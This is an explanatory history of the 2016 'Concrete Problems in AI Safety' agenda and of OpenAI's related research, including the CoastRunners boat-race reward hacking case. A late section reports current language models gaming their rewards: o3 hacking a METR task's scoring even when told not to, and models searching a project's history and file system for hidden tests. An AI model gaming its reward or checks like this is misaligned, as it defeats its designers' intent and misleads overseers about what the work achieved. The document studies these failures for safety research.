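# The five problems of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and OpenAI's research, 2016–2019

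## The five problems and OpenAI in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others wrote it at Google Brain (an AI research group inside Google), OpenAI, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. It names five problems that lead to accidents: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, about half a year old, and it hired one of the paper's two lead authors within weeks. Its research up to the end of 2019 covered the five problems very unevenly.

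Several of the problems only make full sense in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts) tries something in an environment, and a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The reward can be the score in a video game or the distance a simulated robot runs in ten seconds. Daniel Ziegler, who joined OpenAI's safety team in 2018, gave these examples to Wiblin and Harris in *PhD or programming?* (2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He added that for more interesting tasks, too many things matter for anyone to write the reward function down.

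A learning system tries to maximise an objective function, which measures its success. A reward function is one kind of objective function. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process goes wrong. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. Second, the designer may know the right objective, or at least be able to ask a person, but find it impractical to check the system against it often. Third, the objective may be right, but the learning can go wrong because the system has too little data, badly chosen data or too crude a model of the world.

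### The wrong objective

A negative side effect is harm to some part of the environment that the objective leaves out. The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Suppose its designer rewards it for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Knocking the vase over is quicker and doesn't reduce the robot's reward, since the reward function doesn't account for vases. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might still damage electrical sockets, walls, or something else nobody thought of.

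Amodei and colleagues wanted a remedy that would carry over from task to task, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture alone. A naive version penalises the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the environment's present state, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. This fails because it gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make.

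"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in a toy environment with one simple goal, such as moving a block, and many kinds of obstacles, such as vases. The experiment would test whether an agent learns to avoid the obstacles without being explicitly told to. The goal would stay the same, but the obstacle course would change at random in every episode so that the agent couldn't just memorise a route. Later experiments would use real environments and eventually test transfer to entirely new applications.

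In reward hacking, the objective does refer to what the designer cares about, but the agent scores well in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess in an office can disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. One cause is that agents see only part of the world, so designers reward what the agent perceives. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. For example, a robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour the bleach down the drain. At the extreme, an agent tampers with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward, which researchers call wireheading.

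Reward hacking had already happened in simpler systems. Amodei and colleagues cite an evolutionary search for a circuit that could keep time, which instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. (OpenAI's own best-known case, a boat in a racing game, came later in 2016.) Most earlier work on the problem was theoretical, however, and they wanted experiments that would induce it on purpose. They suggested more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a device from an earlier study that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward. Researchers can add such a box to any environment, but Amodei and colleagues thought it would be more valuable to build environments where the opportunity arises naturally, such as a physics simulation rich enough for an agent to alter the light reaching its own sensors. A good learning method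 would achieve the external goal across many environments of this kind.

### An objective that costs too much to check

The cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and put stray cellphones aside. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but in Conn's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Amodei pointed out that nobody would buy a robot that did that. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting the intended behaviour when full evaluation is too expensive to give often. (The paper's abstract has "scalable supervision" for the same thing.)

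The true objective might be how happy a user would be after spending a few hours looking over the robot's work. Training needs far more evaluations than users could provide this way, so designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals leave out some of what the user cares about, and the robot can learn to game them. Poor oversight therefore makes side effects and reward hacking worse, and progress on oversight may help with both, which makes it harder to classify a project under a single problem.

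Amodei and colleagues framed the problem of scalable oversight fairly precisely as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes, but it is judged on its performance across all of them. In the active version, it can also request the reward for moments it chooses, but should do so sparingly. The baseline method discards the episodes without a visible reward and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest, which is generally very slow. A better method would also learn from the discarded episodes, for example by training a model to predict the missing rewards.

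The experiments increase in difficulty. The first uses a standard control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart or swinging up a pendulum, and shows the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes to test whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward shown every time. The next uses Atari games, where a few well-chosen requests for the reward, such as on the frames of *Space Invaders* in which enemy ships blow up, might be enough to infer the scoring. The last uses a task with a much more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion, where a person could supply the rewards directly if the method needed few enough of them.

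### Failures of learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Safe exploration means trying them without causing a catastrophe. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The worst outcome of exploring in an Atari game is losing some points, but a real helicopter can crash.

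Engineers often prevent crashes with a hand-written rule that overrides the learned controls when the helicopter gets too low. This works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems, although many of the existing methods had not yet been applied to deep neural networks. They asked for a broad suite of toy environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls, covering both physical and abstract catastrophes. The pitfalls would need to be regular enough for a clever agent to foresee them, but varied enough that it couldn't overfit to a few. The eventual goal was a single architecture that could learn to avoid catastrophe in every environment in the suite.

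Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A robot trained on factory floors may bring harsh cleaning materials into an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap the first time it meets one. In the paper's notation, the system trains on a distribution $p_0$ and then faces a distribution $p^*$. The paper's definition of reasonable performance on $p^*$ is that the system often does well and detects when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

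The second part came from the experience of some of the authors, who had watched speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore suggested training a state-of-the-art recogniser on a standard dataset and having it give well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The transcriptions of the unfamiliar speech didn't have to be good, but the fix couldn't harm performance on the original data.

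### The authors and OpenAI's part

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. John Schulman was the only author to list OpenAI as an affiliation, but according to the acknowledgements, Christiano did a minority of the work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, welcomed Christiano to the team in a 2016 *Team update*, describing him as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety.

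The choice of problems was partly diplomatic. Amodei told Conn that the existing technical work was scattered across unconnected parts of the literature, while writers such as Nick Bostrom dealt with machines far beyond any that existed. The paper was meant to fill the gap between the two. Writing for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. Years later, in a conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company Amodei, Olah and others went on to start, Olah called the paper "almost a kind of political project" to collect problems that people already found reasonable and get credible authors from different institutions behind them. Olah talked to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. Olah thought the list of problems hadn't held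 up that well.

That verdict affects how much to blame a laboratory for skipping one of the five problems. If "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included them partly because colleagues would accept them, skipping one may have been sound judgement. Governments now sponsor this sort of consensus-building. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, came out of an international meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026.

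OpenAI announced the paper on 21 June 2016. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Brockman credited Google Brain researchers with leading the work and restated the problems with some examples of their own. These included an agent that learns to navigate without ever falling off a ledge and an image classifier that shows appropriate uncertainty about new kinds of images. They also wrote that people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments.

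A day earlier, the laboratory's leaders had published four technical goals (OpenAI, 2016): a metric for progress, a robot that does housework, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that can solve a wide variety of games. The statement opened with the mission of building safe AI, but none of the four goals was a safety project.

Amodei moved to OpenAI in July 2016, and OpenAI mentioned the paper when it introduced him in a staff update that August. By January 2017 the laboratory had 45 people, and OpenAI's *Team update* listed Christiano among former interns who had joined full-time. A grant from Open Philanthropy followed in March. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes it as $30 million over three years, with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joining OpenAI's board and helping oversee its safety and governance work. Karnofsky had already welcomed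 the paper in a 2016 post, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which mentioned that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. According to the grant page, however, most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art.

In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), that OpenAI had about 55 people and that its safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third member due in a few weeks. By April 2019 the team had grown to four subteams, according to *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), a set of slides by Geoffrey Irving, one of its researchers. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and returned in September 2026 as a board member, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

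### What counts as work on a problem

Two or three of OpenAI's 55 people were safety researchers, so much of the work that touched the five problems was bound to come from outside the safety team. It therefore helps to ask three things about each project: whether its authors presented it as work on one of the problems, whether the safety team did it, and whether it tests the problem as the 2016 paper defined it.

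Whether research addresses one of the five problems, whether a safety team does it, and whether safety motivates it are questions that often have different answers. Amodei told Wiblin that some work on transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task to do another) was only "a little bit safety motivated", although part of the idea was to have environments broad enough for distributional shift to show up. A member of the safety team did this work, which was close to one of the five problems. Irving's slides include a Foresight subteam, which belonged to the safety team but worked on none of the five problems. It studied how neural networks improve with scale, to help predict when very capable AI might arrive. Someone with no interest in accidents can also build a set of game levels to compare learning algorithms and end up measuring distributional shift.

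The paper's definitions are the hardest of the three tests to pass. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asks for agents that perform well in unfamiliar settings and can tell when they are performing badly, but an agent's score on unfamiliar levels measures only the first ability. A project on safe exploration also has to count catastrophes during training, because an agent that is careful by the end may have had many along the way.

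## The boat-race demonstration of reward hacking

On 21 December 2016, six months after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", OpenAI published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a case of reward hacking in its own experiments. The agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Most people would nevertheless take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

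The agent played CoastRunners through Universe, OpenAI's new software for training and measuring agents. The game was part of an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

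Clark and Amodei added that the agent scored higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. This matters more than the comparison with people, since an agent could beat people just by steering better.

### Why circling paid

The total reward an agent collects over an episode is called its return. An example with invented numbers shows how circling in the lagoon could give a higher return than racing. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and the game stops after 80 seconds, just long enough to finish the race. A boat that races to the finish hits 20 targets on the way. A boat in the lagoon completes a circuit every 10 seconds and hits three targets each time, so it makes eight circuits:

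$$\text{racing: } 20 \times 100 = 2{,}000 \qquad\qquad \text{circling: } 8 \times 3 \times 100 = 2{,}400$$

Circling wins by 20 percent. The fires and collisions don't enter the calculation, because the score doesn't charge for them.

An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, which accompanies a 2025 textbook on the value alignment problem, asks students whether this would have prevented the exploit. With the numbers above, any bonus over 400 points makes racing the better choice. But suppose the game runs for 120 seconds, the lagoon is next to the start and the bonus is 500. Racing at once now earns 2,500 points, and circling the whole time earns 3,600. The best plan is to circle for 40 seconds and then race, which earns 1,200 + 2,000 + 500 = 3,700, so the bonus gets the boat to finish but doesn't stop it from circling first. If there were no time limit,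 and later points counted as much as earlier ones, the boat could always score more by circling once more before racing.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Researchers had met this failure in the 1990s when they used reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, used their bicycle example in a lecture at the University of Toronto a month before OpenAI's post.

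Klassen's simplified version has a bicycle on a short line of positions. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. The bicycle now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point each time. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 points for every step back. The bicycle then loses 2 points each time it goes forward and back, as it did before the bonus was added.

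Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses around a closed loop from A to B to C and back to A are

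$$[\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + [\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + [\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = 0.$$

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potentials cancel. Potential works like height on a hill, where walkers who return to their starting point have climbed exactly as far as they have descended.

With discounting, the bonuses over $T$ steps add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_T$ the last, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonuses can't make one policy (a way of choosing actions) better than another.

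The targets in the lagoon don't follow this rule. After a circuit, the boat is back where it started and the same three targets are standing again, but it has 300 more points, which no choice of potentials could produce. A potential-based bonus for a boat race could use the distance along the course, so the boat would earn points for going forward and lose the same number for going back.

Ng and colleagues proved that a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added reward may change them unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a common family of learning algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's first guesses about future reward. Good first guesses help the agent learn faster, so the bonus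 can be useful even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Applying the theorem alone would not have fixed OpenAI's agent, though. The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy under the original reward unchanged, and in CoastRunners the original reward was the target score. Circling in the lagoon would therefore have remained the best policy even if OpenAI had added such a bonus for progress. OpenAI would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing.

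### Publicity and retellings

The post was more outreach than research paper. It was short, used almost no technical language, and included a video of the boat going in circles. Clark and Amodei linked to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for readers who wanted the longer argument. A week later, Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, called the post an "entertaining and instructive demonstration of reward hacking".

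Amodei presented the video at Asilomar, California, on 4 January 2017. His slides, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* (Amodei, 2017), list the five problems and then show the boat under the title "Reward Hacking in the Wild". This was a lightning talk at a workshop for Future of Life Institute grantees, according to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017). The larger conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles followed the workshop, so Amodei's first audience there included many people who already worked on AI safety.

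As the example spread widely, some details changed. Several publications call the targets "powerups", including the paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This has some basis, since Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that the targets also gave the boat a burst of speed. Broadview Press calls CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI did not.

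The AI Incident Database lists the boat race as Incident 65, *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*, and names OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed. An automatic classifier labelled the incident "post-deployment", although the agent was part of an internal experiment. Counts of real-world AI failures based on such databases should probably exclude it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the boat lost every race and that its true reward was always zero. OpenAI reported no race results, and the zero is a modelling choice that serves the paper's theory, which separates the reward an agent observes from the true reward its designers have in mind. While the boat circles the lagoon, its observed reward is higher than its true reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that if any reward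 might be wrong in any way, no agent can do much better than the worst possible one. In that case, an agent has as much reason to doubt the reward at the finish line as the rewards in the lagoon. It therefore needs outside information, and one source they recommended was the occasional careful human evaluation that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed for scalable oversight.

The most consequential change is in *Specification gaming*, an article from DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, and they used this to illustrate shaping rewards that aren't potential-based. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, and Amodei told Wiblin that the researchers couldn't change how the game awarded them. In DeepMind's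 version, someone added a badly chosen bonus to a sound goal, a mistake the 1999 theorem explains how to avoid. In OpenAI's account, nobody added a bonus. The researchers relied on the game's existing score to represent their goal, and the theorem doesn't cover when that is justified.

### Objections to the demonstration

One can argue that nothing went wrong, since the agent's task was to score points and it scored many. Krakovna and colleagues accept this from the perspective of people who develop learning algorithms. When the purpose is to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given objective, an unexpected loophole is a good sign. Amodei accepted it too, and told Wiblin that circling was "the correct solution" for getting the most points.

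Amodei answered that the mapping from a reward function to the behaviour it produces is "very twisted". Small changes in the reward can cause large changes in behaviour, and people can confidently misread what a reward function means. The invented numbers above illustrate the first part. With an 80-second limit, a finishing bonus of 399 points leaves the boat in the lagoon and a bonus of 401 sends it to the finish. Hardly anyone comparing the two reward functions would expect opposite behaviour. OpenAI didn't test this. It reported on an agent trained with one score and never varied that score. The boat is good evidence that a reward can mislead the people who use it, but the claim about small changes rests on argument alone.

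Another complaint, which has some merit, is that a careful designer would have noticed the lagoon. The bicycle example was 18 years old by then, and similar failures are taught in lectures. A course at Brown University (2024), for instance, used a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, and so keeps touching the ball and never tries to score. On the other hand, Amodei had just co-led a paper that described reward hacking at length, and OpenAI's researchers still made the assumption. They also hadn't designed the reward, because it came with the game. Care would probably have been enough for CoastRunners, but Universe was supposed to give agents access to thousands of games, and nobody was going to check where the targets were in all of them.

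Skalse and colleagues found a theoretical limit to what care can achieve. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Writing $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the expected returns under the two reward functions, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In CoastRunners, $\pi$ is racing and $\pi'$ is circling. Circling earns a higher score ($J_1$), but racing better meets the designers' real goal ($J_2$). Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. A simplified stand-in for the real goal therefore can't be guaranteed safe from hacking. They acknowledge that the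 definition is very strict. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if no training run would ever find them, so many hackable rewards may work well in practice.

One game proves little. Clark and Amodei didn't name the learning algorithm, give the number of training runs or human players, or mention whether agents had exploited other games in the benchmark, so readers can't tell from the post how common the problem was. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of such behaviour by April 2020, which shows that the boat race wasn't an isolated case, but a list made up only of failures doesn't give a rate either.

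The boat race clearly belongs with the work on the five problems. OpenAI presented it as an instance of the failures in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a member of the safety team co-wrote the post, and the behaviour fits the paper's definition of reward hacking. Nobody had designed the lagoon to produce this behaviour. Clark and Amodei offered only suggestions for preventing it.

### The three proposed remedies

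Clark and Amodei recommended designing reward functions carefully and then listed three lines of research that OpenAI was exploring.

- **Learning from demonstrations.** The agent imitates people instead of maximising a score. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, so an agent that copied them would too.
- **Human feedback.** People judge the quality of the agent's episodes, or share the controls with it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of this might have stopped the circling.
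- **Transfer from similar games.** The agent trains on many games and infers a "common sense" reward for a new one. Most racing games are about finishing, so it might give finishing priority over the quirks of the CoastRunners score.

They were most doubtful about transfer. An agent that had played many racing games in which leaving the road carries a small penalty might conclude that leaving the road also matters little when the stakes are higher. A neural network that inferred the reward might also assign high values to strange situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and the agent could then seek them out. This would also be reward hacking, but of a learned reward instead of the game's score.

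OpenAI did not try any of the three approaches on the boat in the post. Its safety team went furthest with human feedback. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin about a method in which people compare pairs of video clips and a network learns the reward from their choices. He described it as work on both reward hacking and scalable supervision.

### Reward hacking in current models

Researchers have since adapted the boat race to test language models. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind included a miniature version in a set of simple grid environments for testing safety. The agent gets points for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its actual progress around the track. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grid to text and gave it to language models without explaining the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping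 on and off one arrow, with a hidden score of about 13. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored about 48, close to the maximum.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned the back-and-forth trick, earning about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near zero. The trick earned no more than racing, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 visible points by doing laps. In CoastRunners, by contrast, staying in the lagoon earned more than racing. The smaller models found the trick first, and training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap. This result is more worrying than OpenAI's because it suggests that correcting the reward so that racing earns as much as cheating may not be enough.

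Reward hacking is now common in models that write software. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model eventually hacked the reward in every run of one research-engineering task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function in the first set. Asking the model to stop made little difference. In METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, the rate on one task was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with a request not to cheat, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

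In *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui tested leading models on programming problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, first checking the project's history for the official fix, then its underlying storage, and then the rest of the file system for hidden tests. This happened mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes it to earlier training in environments that did leak answers, where looking for them had earned reward.

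## Universe, the planned testbed for three of the problems

The boat race came from Universe, which OpenAI had released on 5 December 2016, sixteen days before it published the boat post. Universe was software that let an AI agent use ordinary computer programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), described the goal as a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar programs quickly, and didn't mention safety.

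OpenAI Gym, released that April, gave researchers a common way to connect an agent to an environment. Universe extended this to programs that weren't designed for agents. Each program ran in its own container, an isolated package of software, and the agent connected to it through VNC, a standard protocol for controlling a computer remotely. The container sent the agent a picture of the screen up to 60 times a second, and the agent sent back key presses and mouse movements. A separate channel carried the reward.

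With Atari games, researchers could read the score, which served as the reward, directly from the game's memory. Every browser game stored its score differently, so OpenAI built a neural network to read it off the screen.

The first release included 1,000 Flash games, small games that run in a web browser, but only 100 had reward functions. It also had 80 simple browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games by then and thought about ten times as many existed.

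### The safety plans

Amodei helped build Universe. The launch credits list him under the reinforcement learning baselines and the first agent results. He later told Wiblin he had been "really excited" about the project because he saw it as a testbed for safety.

Amodei's slides from January 2017 give the best idea of what he had in mind. After listing the five problems, he linked to the boat video for reward hacking, one video for safe exploration, made with help from the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and two for distributional shift. He linked to none for side effects or scalable supervision. The slides show that Amodei had something to demonstrate on each of the first three problems, but they don't describe what the agents did or how often they did it.

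The plan for distributional shift is clearer because Amodei explained it to Wiblin. With a hundred Flash racing games, one could train an agent on one game, move it to another and see how it "behaves badly". In the notation of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the first game supplies the training distribution $p_0$ and the second supplies $p^*$. Racing games suit this test because they mostly share an aim, and a person who has learned one can usually manage the next, but their tracks, graphics, controls and scoring differ. The shift would also be natural, since different people had made the games for their own reasons.

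As Amodei described it, the experiment would have tested only whether an agent does well in the new game, not whether it notices when it is doing badly. To test that, the researchers would have needed some signal from the agent, such as a stated confidence or a request for help, and Amodei didn't mention one. It would also have been hard to tell why an agent failed, since the second game could differ from the first in road texture, steering and scoring rule all at once. A hundred racing games was also ambitious, because it would have required using every Flash game in the first release that had a reward function.

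Amodei also wanted to study what he called open-world problems, in which an agent has a very large space to explore and many possible actions. An Atari game offers at most 18 actions at a time. A keyboard and mouse allow far more, which gives an agent more ways to do harm while experimenting. This is probably why Universe looked useful for studying safe exploration.

In late 2016, Clark and Amodei ended their OpenAI post about the boat with the hope that Universe would help them discover and address new failures "at a rapid pace". In a review of that December's NIPS machine learning conference, Krakovna thought Universe and DeepMind Lab, a rival platform announced at the same time, were promising for testing safety properties.

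### Why the platform didn't work

The early results looked good. OpenAI started with Pong, one of the easiest Atari games, and ran it at four times the normal speed. Its starter agent learned in an hour to score +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing at the same speed scored −11. Agents also learned several of the racing games after standard adjustments. The browser tasks were harder because an agent pressing keys at random rarely succeeded, but some agents could solve them after imitating recordings of people.

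The trouble was that Universe games kept running while the agent chose an action. An ordinary research environment shows a frame and waits for the agent to act before computing the next one. Over the public internet, a Universe frame took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, choosing an action took 10, and the action took another 30 to have an effect. At 60 frames a second, the game advanced nine frames in that time. According to the starter agent's instructions, in a copy hosted by Tencent Cloud, the greater this lag, the harder the environment was for the learning algorithms of the time.

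The lag also fluctuated, so the same key press in the same situation could have different effects. This made it harder for an agent to learn what its actions did. It also made results harder to compare, because two laboratories running the same algorithm on the same game would face somewhat different tasks if one had a faster network.

Amodei blamed a related problem. Reinforcement learning usually runs many workers in parallel, each playing its own copy of the game. He told Wiblin that connecting to games through VNC forced the workers to run out of step with one another, which turned out to be very hard to combine with machine learning, for complicated reasons that the team only understood later.

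He didn't go into those reasons, but one may be the starter agent's learning algorithm. OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* used a version of A3C, in which each worker plays for a while, works out how the shared neural network should change and sends in its correction whenever it is ready. By then, other workers may have changed the network, so the correction was calculated for a policy no longer in use. This can't be the whole explanation, since A3C had already worked well on Atari games that paused until the agent acted. Most likely the outdated corrections and the unpredictable lag made each other worse.

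In 2018 OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't been able to get good results from Universe. It attributed this to the environments, which ran asynchronously, could only run in real time, and were often unreliable because they depended on detecting things from the screen.

Some arithmetic shows how much real time costs. In one experiment with the online game slither.io, OpenAI's agent generally controlled 32 copies of the game at 5 frames a second, which comes to 160 decisions a second. Ten million decisions, a modest amount of training for agents of that period, would take

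$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{32 \times 5} = 62{,}500 \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ hours}.$$

Training a separate agent on each of a hundred racing games, one after another, would then take 72 days, not including any experiments in transferring an agent from one game to another. Flash games played through a remote desktop also couldn't run faster than real time, whereas a simulator that waits for the agent can run much faster if the agent is quick.

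The unreliable screen reading would have been a particular problem for research on reward hacking. If the network misread the score, the agent received a reward the game had not awarded, and training would reinforce whatever the agent had just done. Researchers would then have had to work out whether a strange behaviour exploited the game's rules or the score reader, because these two forms of reward hacking call for different remedies.

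By July 2017, Amodei said, OpenAI was "to some extent" de-emphasising Universe. He still liked the idea and called the project "a little bit ahead of its time". OpenAI was working on a more synchronous version that would be better suited to benchmarking. This became Gym Retro, a collection of old console games, and OpenAI's *universe* code repository now has a notice that Retro has replaced it.

### What the safety plans lost

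Amodei talked to Wiblin about replacing a tool, and expected the new version to serve the same purpose. He didn't say that OpenAI had cancelled any safety experiments, so any setback to the safety plans is an inference.

The clearest loss is the racing experiment, which would have fit naturally in the transfer learning benchmark that OpenAI had promised at the launch for the "upcoming weeks". That benchmark doesn't seem to have appeared. OpenAI's work on how agents cope with unfamiliar game levels dates from 2018 and later, and its main project on safe exploration, Safety Gym, came out in November 2019, almost three years after Amodei's talk. The boat race seems to be the only failure in Universe that OpenAI wrote up in any detail, although the aim had been to find new ones at a rapid pace.

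The delay was due partly to the software and partly to a shortage of staff. The safety team had only two people, who were already putting much of their effort into learning rewards from human judgements.

Universe also had a weakness as a safety testbed that better engineering wouldn't have fixed. Its great advantage was that it needed no access to a program's internals, but safety experiments often need that access to count an agent's catastrophes, record which obstacles it broke, or compare its score with its real progress around a course. In a commercial Flash game, researchers could get this information only by watching the agent play or by building another screen reader for each game.

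That probably made Universe better for discovering failures than for measuring them. Its games came from hundreds of developers who had never considered what a reinforcement learning agent might do with their scoring rules, and such a collection tends to reveal failures like the one in the CoastRunners lagoon. Researchers who already know which failure they want to study are usually better off building a small environment they fully control.

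### The safety environments in Gym

OpenAI had a few small environments of this kind before it released Universe. In June 2016, Christiano and Brockman said for OpenAI that some of the five problems were already turning up in Gym. They didn't name the environments, but Gym had a group called "safety" whose contents fit the remark.

Thoma, a programmer who wrote about reinforcement learning agents, printed a list of every environment in Gym while it still included the safety group. Seven of the more than 750 entries are recognisably the safety environments, and most of the others are variants of Atari games. The list gives only each environment's name, what the agent observes and what it can do, but this is enough to work out roughly what the seven tested.

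| Environments | Difference from the ordinary task | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SemisuperPendulum (Noise, Random and Decay) | Same observations and actions | Learning when the reward is noisy or often hidden |
| PredictActionsCartpole | The agent also outputs five further actions | Announcing what it will do next |
| PredictObsCartpole | The agent also outputs five observations | Announcing what it expects to see |
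| OffSwitchCartpole (two versions) | The agent also observes a value with two settings | Behaviour around an off switch |

The three pendulum environments match the 2016 paper most closely. In each, an agent has to swing up a pendulum. Its observations and actions are the same as in the ordinary version, so the difference is presumably in the reward. "Semisuper" is short for semi-supervised, and the paper's first proposed experiment on scalable oversight would use a task like this. The three names suggest that one version added noise to the reward, another showed it at random and the third showed it less and less often.

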